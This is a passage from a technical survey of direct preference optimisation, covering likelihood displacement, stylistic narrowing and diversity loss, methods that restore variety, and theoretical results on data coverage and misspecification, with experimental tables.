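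*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the KL penalty. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective that penalises changes only to the probabilities of responses in the data, so moving probability to unseen responses carries no penalty. If some unseen response is at least as good as those in the data, the optimal policy cuts every response in the data to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This minimum fall of 1 nat is far smaller than the 48-nat fall in Llama's refusal training. The proof shows that the loss permits displacement, but it does not establish how far the probabilities will fall in training.

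Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides beta for each response by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. If the preferred response falls to half its reference probability, its beta doubles, which counteracts a further fall. In Pipano and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SquaredPO caused less displacement than DPO and performed competitively.

As of late 2026, the leading explanation for displacement was still that the model represents the two responses similarly. Predicting where the lost probability will go is harder. For one-word answers, the output vectors show which tokens will gain probability, but Razin and colleagues found no similarly simple rule for longer responses.

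Keeping the probability of the preferred response steady does not prevent every kind of harm. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a length-normalised form of DPO with an SFT term. The implicit reward of the preferred responses stayed within 0.08 of zero while that of the rejected responses fell to −14.2, and the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target. The same paper cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original DPO after a correction for multiple tests.

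## How stylistically uniform pairs narrow a model

A model narrows when its responses to the same prompt lose variety. A user who asks for ten stories gets ten versions of one story, or every answer is a bulleted list. DPO can cause this even when the labels are correct and the preferred responses are good.

A uniform style can narrow a model when it appears mostly in the preferred responses, because DPO then learns the style as though it were quality. If both responses in every pair share the style, DPO learns little about it. A reader has to see the rejected responses too to know which case applies.

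### When style cancels and when it counts as quality

Suppose 80% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected responses use bullet points, and the reference model uses them half the time. In the density-ratio formula for the optimum, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for responses with bullet points and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for responses without them. The first ratio is six times the second, so the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of using bullet points by $6^{1/\beta}$.

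| Beta | Odds multiplied by | Optimal share of responses in style A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 97% |
| 0.1 | about 60 million | almost 100% |

If the style instead appears in 80% of both preferred and rejected responses, both ratios are 1, and the optimum keeps the reference model's rate of 50% at any beta. SFT on the preferred responses would move the model towards 80%. The cancellation in DPO is only approximate, since the two responses use the same formatting in different contexts. It also doesn't apply to SFT, which teaches a shared style by imitation. Many developers run SFT on the preferred responses first, or add an SFT term to the DPO loss to counter likelihood displacement.

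If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, as the formula assumes, 56% of pairs differ in style, and style A wins six of those comparisons for every one it loses. If a judge instead sorts two candidates into better and worse, the same 80% and 40% are compatible with other win-to-loss ratios, from 3 to 1 up to style A never losing. Even a ratio of 3 to 1 multiplies the odds of style A by about 59,000 at a beta of 0.1.

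Real training usually stops well short of this. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum in the example requires a margin of about 18 nats between responses that differ only in style. Once style A has gained 10 nats, each pair it wins carries much less weight than each pair it loses, so the net push towards the optimum is about a third of what it was at the start. A developer who makes one or two passes over the data at a low learning rate may never get near the optimum.

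The formula also treats style as the only difference between the responses. In real pairs, the preferred response may also be more accurate or more complete. As the policy learns those differences, the margins grow and the weights fall, so training pushes the policy less towards the preferred style. How much the policy learns from style rather than content depends on which differences are easiest to learn, and bullet points are easier to learn than accuracy.

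### The bold-heading experiment

Geng and colleagues isolated one style feature, the number of bold section headings in a response. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in several ways on responses with known numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings, preferred | Headings, rejected | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
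| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the model's average number of headings towards three. DPO with three-heading responses preferred over two-heading ones raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. With the pairs reversed, the average fell to 1.1, below the count in either training response. When both responses had three headings, about half as many as the model normally wrote, the average barely changed because the effects of the two responses cancelled almost exactly, as in the formula.

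No training response had anywhere near 81 headings, so the model went far beyond its training data in the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses. No pair penalised extra headings, because the response with more headings always won. In an ordinary dataset a heavily formatted response sometimes loses, so the margin can stop growing at a finite value and a rise this large is unlikely. SFT can also overshoot. Training on responses with nine headings produced a model that wrote 24.6 on average, which imitation alone does not explain.

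### One author for all the preferred responses

Having one model write all the preferred responses is the simplest way to give them a distinctive style. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did this when adapting Llama-3.1-8B from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote every preferred news summary, and the rejected summary was the original one from the dataset.

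To measure variety, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and converted each summary into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity, defined as one minus the average similarity between these vectors, was 0.23 after DPO on the Reddit pairs and 0.06–0.07 after DPO or similar methods on the single-author pairs. Variety in wording also fell, from about 0.86 to 0.51 on a measure of distinct phrases. With the same change of data, the DPO model's win rate against the original news summaries rose from 58.1% to 78.5%, so a developer who tracked only win rates would have seen an improvement.

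DPO did not cause all of the loss in variety, because the SFT stage before it also used the large model's summaries. Summaries of one article also need to differ less than stories do, and some of the lost variety may have been errors. With a tenth of the pairs, the DPO model still won 77.1% of comparisons on news, so more pairs from the same source added almost nothing to the win rate.

Answers written by one human community can have a similar effect on tone. In the same paper, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers, then asked them questions from a cooking forum. One question was why people put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. Before this training, the model answered that the vegetables flavour the gravy. After DPO on the engineering pairs, it answered that they stop the bird from sticking, keep fat from smoking and reduce the risk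 of an oven fire. The researchers give this as an illustration and do not count how often it happened, but they report that automated judges frequently scored such answers as helpful.

### Annotators and judges who prefer familiar text

Pairs written by many authors can still favour one style if the people or models labelling them favour it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare chatbots, lists answer style among the biases in the site's votes and says it is difficult to separate from genuine preference. The handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another bias, prefix bias, in which the opening of a response disproportionately influences the label. It considers formatting habits easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

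Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed a more general cause, typicality bias. People find familiar text easier to process and tend to like it more for that reason, so annotators may prefer the more conventional of two equally good responses. The paper models this by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

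Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, and the base model's log-probability stands for how typical the text is. (The full version also has a noise term.) If $\alpha$ is positive, annotators like typical text for its own sake. Putting this reward into the solution of the RLHF objective, with the base model as the reference model, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

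Equally useful responses have the same exponential term, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An exponent above 1 sharpens the distribution. If the reference model produces two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, an exponent of 2 changes the split to 69% and 31%, and an exponent of 5 changes it to 88% and 12%. The paper gives the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and produced the same one each time.

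Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more predictable one tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 when they used Llama 3.1 405B to measure predictability and 0.65 when they used GLM 4.5.

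The direction of this result is more certain than its size, because the estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, while the derivation applies $\alpha$ to the sum over the whole response. At a beta of 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7 if it applied to the sum. Dividing $\alpha$ by the length of a 100-token response gives an exponent of about 1.06. This can still have a large effect, because the log-probabilities of whole responses differ by many nats. If one of two equally useful 100-token responses is more predictable by 0.4 nats per token, the optimal policy raises its odds over the other about tenfold.

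Responses matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. A clearly organised response may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case the annotators were rewarding clarity. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings cannot distinguish a preference for familiar text from a preference for good writing.

When a language model does the labelling, its own training might strengthen the bias. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this on two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At every stage of training, each model judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. Training hardly changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When they were asked which story was better, training never raised that preference by as much as one percentage point, and the data rule out an increase of more than about five points on the pairs that differed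 most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order of the two stories.

These results weaken the idea that judges learn to prefer bland writing from their own training, but a judge can be slightly biased before that training. OLMo-2's base model already favoured the more predictable story by roughly 2.5 points on an average pair. If labels followed that preference, the more predictable of two equally good stories would win 52.5 to 47.5. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the more predictable story by that ratio to the tenth power, which is 2.7. A bias too small to notice in an audit of individual labels can therefore matter after training. Asking the judge about creativity instead would not have fixed this, because every trained judge failed a basic check on that question. One of them preferred a story with its words in random order to the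 original 87% of the time.

### How much variety disappears during DPO

Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows models most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, all answers to the same question had essentially the same meaning for 40–79% of questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark.

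Nik Khah and Bahreini found a different pattern when they measured how predictable each stage's stories were. When a base model from the other family scored the stories, they were 9% (OLMo-2) and 25% (Zephyr) less surprising per token after SFT, and DPO reversed a little of that. But when the family's own finished model scored them, they became still more predictable after DPO. This suggests that SFT made the writing more conventional in general, while DPO moved it further towards the family's own style. The evidence is stronger for OLMo-2, because Zephyr's finished model is its DPO model, so it scored its own stories.

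The most detailed comparison uses Olmo 3, whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising and mathematics to fiction and contested moral questions. They followed two lines of 7-billion-parameter models, one that reasons at length before it answers (Think) and one that answers directly (Instruct). The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

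| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

DPO removed almost six times as much diversity from the Instruct line as from the Think line, but Instruct's preference pairs may not be the reason. Instruct entered DPO with 62% of the base model's diversity, while Think had 38%. Think's SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and then trained on 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

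Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in how much variety DPO removed mainly to these starting points. Think had less variety to lose, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because DPO also removed a smaller share of it, only 11% compared with about 37% for Instruct. They suggest that when a model is already narrow, both responses in a pair lie close to its usual output, so the gradients are small. This is hard to reconcile with the DPO loss, which gives every pair the same weight at the start, and with Olmo 3's use of pairs written by Qwen models. The two models were also trained on different pairs. Think had about 200,000, while Instruct had about 260,000, which included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Training both starting models on both sets of pairs would separate the effect of the starting point from that of the pairs, but nobody has published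 that experiment.

SFT can restore variety because it copies the variety of its examples, whether that is more or less than the model had before. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human survey answers. Before this training, three of them repeated themselves between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as the human respondents. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. However, more data from the same annotators does not correct typicality bias, because the larger dataset has the same bias.

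Less variety is also sometimes an improvement. If a base model solves a mathematics problem in 9 of 16 attempts and makes seven different mistakes in the others, training that removes the mistakes makes its answers much more alike. To separate this from real narrowing, which persists among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again using only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers.

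Real narrowing, rather than the removal of errors, accounted for 83% of the loss of variety on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, 57–64% in mathematics, and 38% and under 10% on two programming benchmarks. These figures cover all of post-training, so it is unknown how much of DPO's 23% was real narrowing. Removing errors cannot explain the loss in fiction, where no answer is wrong. Sixteen stories from the base model had the variety of about seven completely different stories, and the finished models' stories had the variety of fewer than three. Judges still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time.

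In the Think line's fiction, variety in wording more than tripled while variety in meaning fell by almost two-thirds. The finished model told much the same story in different words, so counting distinct words would have missed the narrowing.

### Making variety part of the preference

If a style that wins most comparisons takes over, a developer can counteract this by building pairs in which less common responses win. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called DivPO. Ordinary DPO would pair the sampled response that has the highest reward with the one that has the lowest. In DivPO, the preferred response is the most unusual of those within a set distance of the top reward, and the rejected response is the most common of those near the bottom. A response can count as unusual because it has a low probability under the model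 or because it contains words that are rare among the samples.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted to generate a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model generated the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 people per model and counted distinct values as a share of the valid outputs. The average over the three attributes was 24% for the original model, 20% after DPO and 45% after DivPO. When the models generated new training responses throughout the run, the average was 9% for DPO and 54% for DivPO. In that setting, a model that becomes less varied also produces less varied training data, which narrows it further. Training and testing used the same single prompt, which made the model's outputs on this task unusually easy to influence.

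The gains in variety were smaller for longer text. When asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title, the DivPO model gave answers that were 74.6% more varied than the DPO model's, but its reward was 6.4% lower. When Llama wrote full paragraphs from the two models' keywords, a DivPO setting with nearly the same reward as DPO gave only 4% more distinct words than DPO, still fewer than the original model gave. Settings that produced more variety than the original model had slightly lower reward than it did.

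Diversified DPO leaves the pairs alone and changes how much each one counts. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, multiply the loss on each pair by the preferred response's deviation, its average distance from the other responses to the same prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_w \log\sigma(\beta \times \text{margin})\big]$$

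If a common style and a rare one each win half of their comparisons, ordinary DPO favours neither. Doubling the weight of the rare style's wins makes the effective split 2 to 1, and at a beta of 0.1 training then settles at a margin of about 7 nats in favour of the rare style.

Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on stories from a Reddit writing forum, using readers' votes as the measure of quality. Five of the paper's authors then compared sets of four stories, reading summaries instead of full stories and not knowing which model had written which set. They found the diversified model's set more varied than GPT-4o's in every case. They also found it more varied than the ordinary DPO model's in 62% of cases and less varied in 26%, but their agreement on this comparison was very low. They preferred the diversified model's best story to GPT-4o's by 68% to 24%, and found no significant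 difference in quality between the diversified and ordinary DPO models.

The method needs several responses per prompt, because with only two, both have the same deviation. With at most four per prompt, quality dropped, probably because the method gives the least unusual response to each prompt a weight of zero and so ignores the pairs in which that response is preferred. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality, as did using higher-quality preferred responses. Both fixes reduced variety, though it stayed above the levels for DPO and DivPO.

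DivPO chooses its pairs from the model's own samples, so it cannot bring back a type of answer that earlier training has nearly eliminated. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore added samples from the base model, the version before any post-training. In their method, ReDiPO, the post-trained model rewrites each base-model response in its own style while keeping the content. After filters remove unsafe and poor responses, the method pairs responses with similar reward scores and marks as preferred the one that is less like any other response to the prompt. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss.

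The rewriting deliberately gives both responses the same style, so that style cancels out and they differ mainly in content. Base models write quite differently from finished ones, so without the rewriting, style would often indicate which response was preferred.

Samuel and colleagues counted how many of ten responses to a prompt were meaningfully different, on the benchmark NoveltyBench:

| Model | Base | Finished model | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
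|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

ReDiPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. When asked to invent an underground monster, the finished Qwen model kept describing the translucent spirit of a lost child, with names such as Hollow Echo and Glimmermaw. Training with DPO or DivPO did not change this pattern, but the model trained with ReDiPO produced ten different kinds of monster. When asked to name a combat sport, the Llama model trained with DPO gave the same sentence about boxing ten times.

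The choice of pairs mattered most. On OLMo, pairing the same responses at random gave a count of 5.8, hardly more than before training, and skipping the rewriting gave 6.6. ReDiPO mostly preserved other abilities, but Llama's accuracy on IFEval fell from 74% to 68%. DivPO did worse on IFEval, at 60%.

Samuel and colleagues also compared ReDiPO with diversified DPO on Qwen, using prompts from the Reddit writing data. Diversified DPO gave more distinct answers (6.8 against 5.9) but had much lower accuracy on IFEval (57% against 82%). It also complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for ReDiPO and 4% for the model before training. The weighting may not have caused these problems, because the two methods used different training data. Diversified DPO trained on stories by Reddit users, while ReDiPO trained on filtered responses in the model's own style, and the comparison has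 no ordinary DPO run on the Reddit stories.

ReDiPO's rewriting can lose the original topic. In a check of 30 rewritten responses per model, Qwen preserved the topic at least partly in only 70% of cases. On factual questions, a preference for unusual answers could reward wrong ones, so Samuel and colleagues recommend the method only for open-ended prompts. They tested only models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured variety of content, and the method is unlikely to restore variety of style because the rewriting gives every response the same voice.

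Prompting can recover some of the lost variety without retraining. *Verbalized Sampling* tests a prompt that asks for several responses together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time and recovered about 67% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that inference-time changes alone cannot solve the problem, but the only one they tested was switching off the Think models' reasoning.

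## Which responses the data cover

A preference dataset contains only a few of the responses that a model could give to each prompt. The DPO loss compares the two responses in a pair and has no term for any other response, so the rest gain or lose probability only as a side effect of training.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The data compare only A with B, and A usually wins. Two very different policies then fit the data equally well:

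| | A | B | C | Margin, A over B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| Policy 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.17 |

Both policies make A four times as likely as B, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss at any beta. Policy 1 moves probability from B to A. Policy 2 takes probability from both and gives C 90%, although no preference pair includes C. This is an extreme case of likelihood displacement. Policy 2 is useless if C is nonsense and the better of the two if C is the best answer, but we can't tell from the data which is true.

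RLHF's KL penalty would be larger for policy 2, because the penalty is averaged over responses sampled from the policy being trained. Policy 2 produces C nine times out of ten, and each time the penalty includes C's log-ratio of 1.5 nats. Among policies that make A four times as likely as B, the one with the smallest KL divergence gives C a probability of 23%, close to policy 1. DPO training never samples from the policy, so it cannot penalise a shift towards responses outside the data.

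### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues used this difference to work out how much coverage each method needs. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the distribution that produced the responses in the pairs. Global coverage means that there is a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\text{glo}}$$

For any response, there is a possible policy that always gives it, so the condition means that every response must have a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$ under $\mu$. The example fails this condition because C never appears in the data. If the reference model had written the responses for the pairs, as Song and colleagues assume in their theorems, C would have appeared 20% of the time and $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be 5.

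Local coverage requires the same bound, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In the example, a policy within 0.15 nats of the reference model can make C at most about 2.2 times as likely as the reference model does, so the local constant is about 2.2 instead of 5.

The theorems compare each trained policy with the best possible one, $\pi^*$. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective, reward minus beta times the KL divergence, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference model. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward. Then

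$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The constants measure how much a small error in the reward can grow when the policy moves towards responses that are rare in the data. RLHF gets the smaller constant because its policy cannot move as far from the reference model. If its reward model scores responses between $-R$ and $R$, the reference model achieves at least $-R$ on the objective, and any other policy achieves at most $R$ minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence. The optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference model, so its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit, because its implicit reward can become arbitrarily large for a response that does not appear in the data.

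To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues constructed a case in which the reference model gives response C zero probability. Suppose the implicit rewards of responses A and B are both too low by only 0.01. At a beta of 0.1, the probabilities of A and B are then $e^{-0.1}$, or 90.5%, of their optimal values, and the other 9.5% goes to C. Because the reference model never generates C, the KL divergence is infinite, so the objective is minus infinity.

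A language model's softmax never gives a response exactly zero probability, so the KL divergence is finite, but it can still be large. If C's log-probability under the reference model is −500, which is ordinary for a long text, a 9.5% chance of writing C adds about 47 nats to the KL divergence. Gopalan and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the construction shows that a disastrous policy can fit the data almost perfectly, but not that DPO training would ever produce it.

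For real text, the constants are too large for the bounds to predict anything. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a total probability of about $10^{-52}$, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{52}$. The local constant can also be enormous. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 20 nats, which allows large changes. The theorems give a reason to expect RLHF to handle gaps in the data better, but they don't quantify the advantage.

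### Adding the missing penalty

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), also from Song and colleagues, restores the KL penalty that DPO leaves out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each training step uses a batch of preference pairs to compute the first term and new responses from the current policy to compute the second, which is a penalty. The new responses don't need labels or a reward model, because the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

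Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. Each figure is an average over three runs:

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The win rates for the 1.4-billion-parameter model varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the result for the larger model is more convincing. HyPO also drifted less from the reference model when training continued for five passes over the data.

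In the general chat experiment, only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained. HyPO raised the length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0 to 30.7, and DPO raised it to 28.4. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better to new responses than DPO's implicit reward does. The KL penalty also does not measure quality. In the example with A, B and C, it would discourage C even if C were the best answer, whereas a reward model might give C a high score.

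### How responses outside the data still move

Pan and colleagues proved a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that is not in the data. This seems to rule out policy 2. They conclude that DPO cannot promote an excellent response that is missing from the pairs.

The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently. According to a companion result, the log-ratio of a response in the data rises if the response wins more of its comparisons than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it wins fewer. When a response wins 73% of its comparisons, its log-ratio rises if the predicted win rate is 60% and falls if it is 80%.

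Even in this setting, the probability of an uncovered response can change, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose a policy is a softmax over one adjustable score for each of A, B and C. Training on A over B raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount. By the time A is four times as likely as B, C's probability has dropped from 20% to 17%, although its score has not changed. In Song and colleagues' simulation without shared features, the unseen responses gained probability on average, so whether uncovered responses gain or lose probability evidently depends on the set-up.

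Neural networks depart much further from the theorem because all responses share the same parameters. If $g_z$ is the gradient of the log-probability of any response $z$, a small step on one preference pair changes that log-probability in proportion to

$$\langle g_z, g_w \rangle - \langle g_z, g_l \rangle$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses. An unseen response gains when it has more in common with the preferred response than with the rejected one, as far as the parameters are concerned. The change is zero only if the two overlaps happen to be equal.

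What matters in a network is therefore less whether a response appears in the data than whether the data contain its features. For policies that score responses by a list of features $\phi(y)$, Song and colleagues replace the ratio of probabilities with the condition

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\phi(y)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \phi(y)\big] \le C, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\phi(y)\,\phi(y)^\top\big]$$

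The quantity in the brackets is large when a response relies on features that vary little in the data. In the earlier example, the data compare two responses, and the best response is a third, unlabelled one. If the first two appear equally often, the quantity is 2 for each of them and 10 for the unseen response. The unseen response would have an infinite ratio under the first definition of coverage, but under this one it is covered, though less well than the other two, and DPO can learn to favour it.

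Pan and colleagues' advice to include high-reward responses in the pairs is still sensible. A developer cannot inspect the features that a network uses, so including a good response directly is more reliable than hoping that the network will generalise correctly to it from other responses.

### Full coverage with too few parameters

Sharing parameters helps when the features fit the true rewards. When they do not, DPO can fail even if every response appears in the data many times, as Gopalan and colleagues showed in October 2025. They proved that DPO, given unlimited data, chooses the reward $r$ that minimises

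$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p_{ij}(r)\big)$$

out of all the rewards that the network can express as implicit rewards. Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the data compare responses $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true chance that $i$ wins, and $p_{ij}(r)$ is the chance that $r$ predicts. If the network can express the true reward, every term can be zero at once and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters is right. The terms then pull in different directions, and the pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence.

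In their one-parameter example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, with $\theta$ starting at zero. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\alpha$, $-\alpha$ and 0, where $\alpha = \beta\theta$. Each pair calls for a different $\alpha$:

| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference the policy can express | Value of α that fits |
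|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | −1 | 2α | −0.5 |
| A minus C | 1 | α | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | −α | −2 |

A negative $\alpha$ raises B, the best response. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C pull $\alpha$ in that direction, while comparisons of A with C pull it the other way. At the starting point, the pull per comparison is 0.46 for A and B, 0.38 for B and C, and 0.23 for A and C. The net pull is therefore harmful when the data compare A with C more than $(0.46 + 0.38)/0.23$, or about 3.65, times as often as each of the other pairs.

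Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the final policy for any mix of comparisons. These are the results at a beta of 1:

| Comparisons of A with C for each comparison of the other pairs | α | Probability of A | of B | of C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 3.65 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
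| Only A with C | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |

With equal counts of each comparison, training improves the policy. At a ratio of ten to one, it makes the best response the least likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the probability of B whatever the counts, because it averages the reward over the policy's own samples.

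Every response has a reference probability of one third, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3. This does not contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average. No value of $\alpha$ comes close to meeting that assumption here. The smallest possible mean squared error is 0.5, and multiplying its square root by 3 gives a bound of 2.1. The bound is true but guarantees nothing, because it is larger than the whole range of the rewards.

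Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives every response in the data an extra adjustable number to account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. A penalty restricts these numbers to values that would not change the RLHF solution when beta is large. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same number. The true rewards (2, 3, 1) then split exactly into (2.5, 2.5, 1) for the extra numbers and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for the policy, so $\alpha$ is −0.5 regardless of the counts.

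When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, AuxDPO raised accuracy from 25.4% to 39.3%, compared with 27.1% for DPO. Training on questions from MMLU-Pro itself gave 52.0% for AuxDPO and 46.6% for DPO. The improvement does not prove that misspecification was the problem, because AuxDPO's extra numbers give every pair its own offset to the margin, which could also help by absorbing wrong labels. Nobody has measured how misspecified a network with billions of parameters is on an ordinary dataset, so it is unclear how often this failure occurs in practice.

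### The model's own responses or someone else's

Developers can cover the responses a model is likely to write by sampling from the model as it trains. Pairs of these responses are called on-policy, while pairs from a public dataset or another model are off-policy. In iterative DPO, developers alternate between collecting on-policy pairs and training on them, so that the data continue to reflect what the model writes as it changes.

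Early work mostly favoured on-policy data. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues compared several losses and sources of data and, according to Song and colleagues, concluded that combining contrastive losses, such as DPO's, with interactive training worked best in practice.

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that whether on-policy data works best depends on the model. They trained each model for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own responses to the same prompts. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs, so differences between annotators cannot explain the results. The table gives length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

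| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

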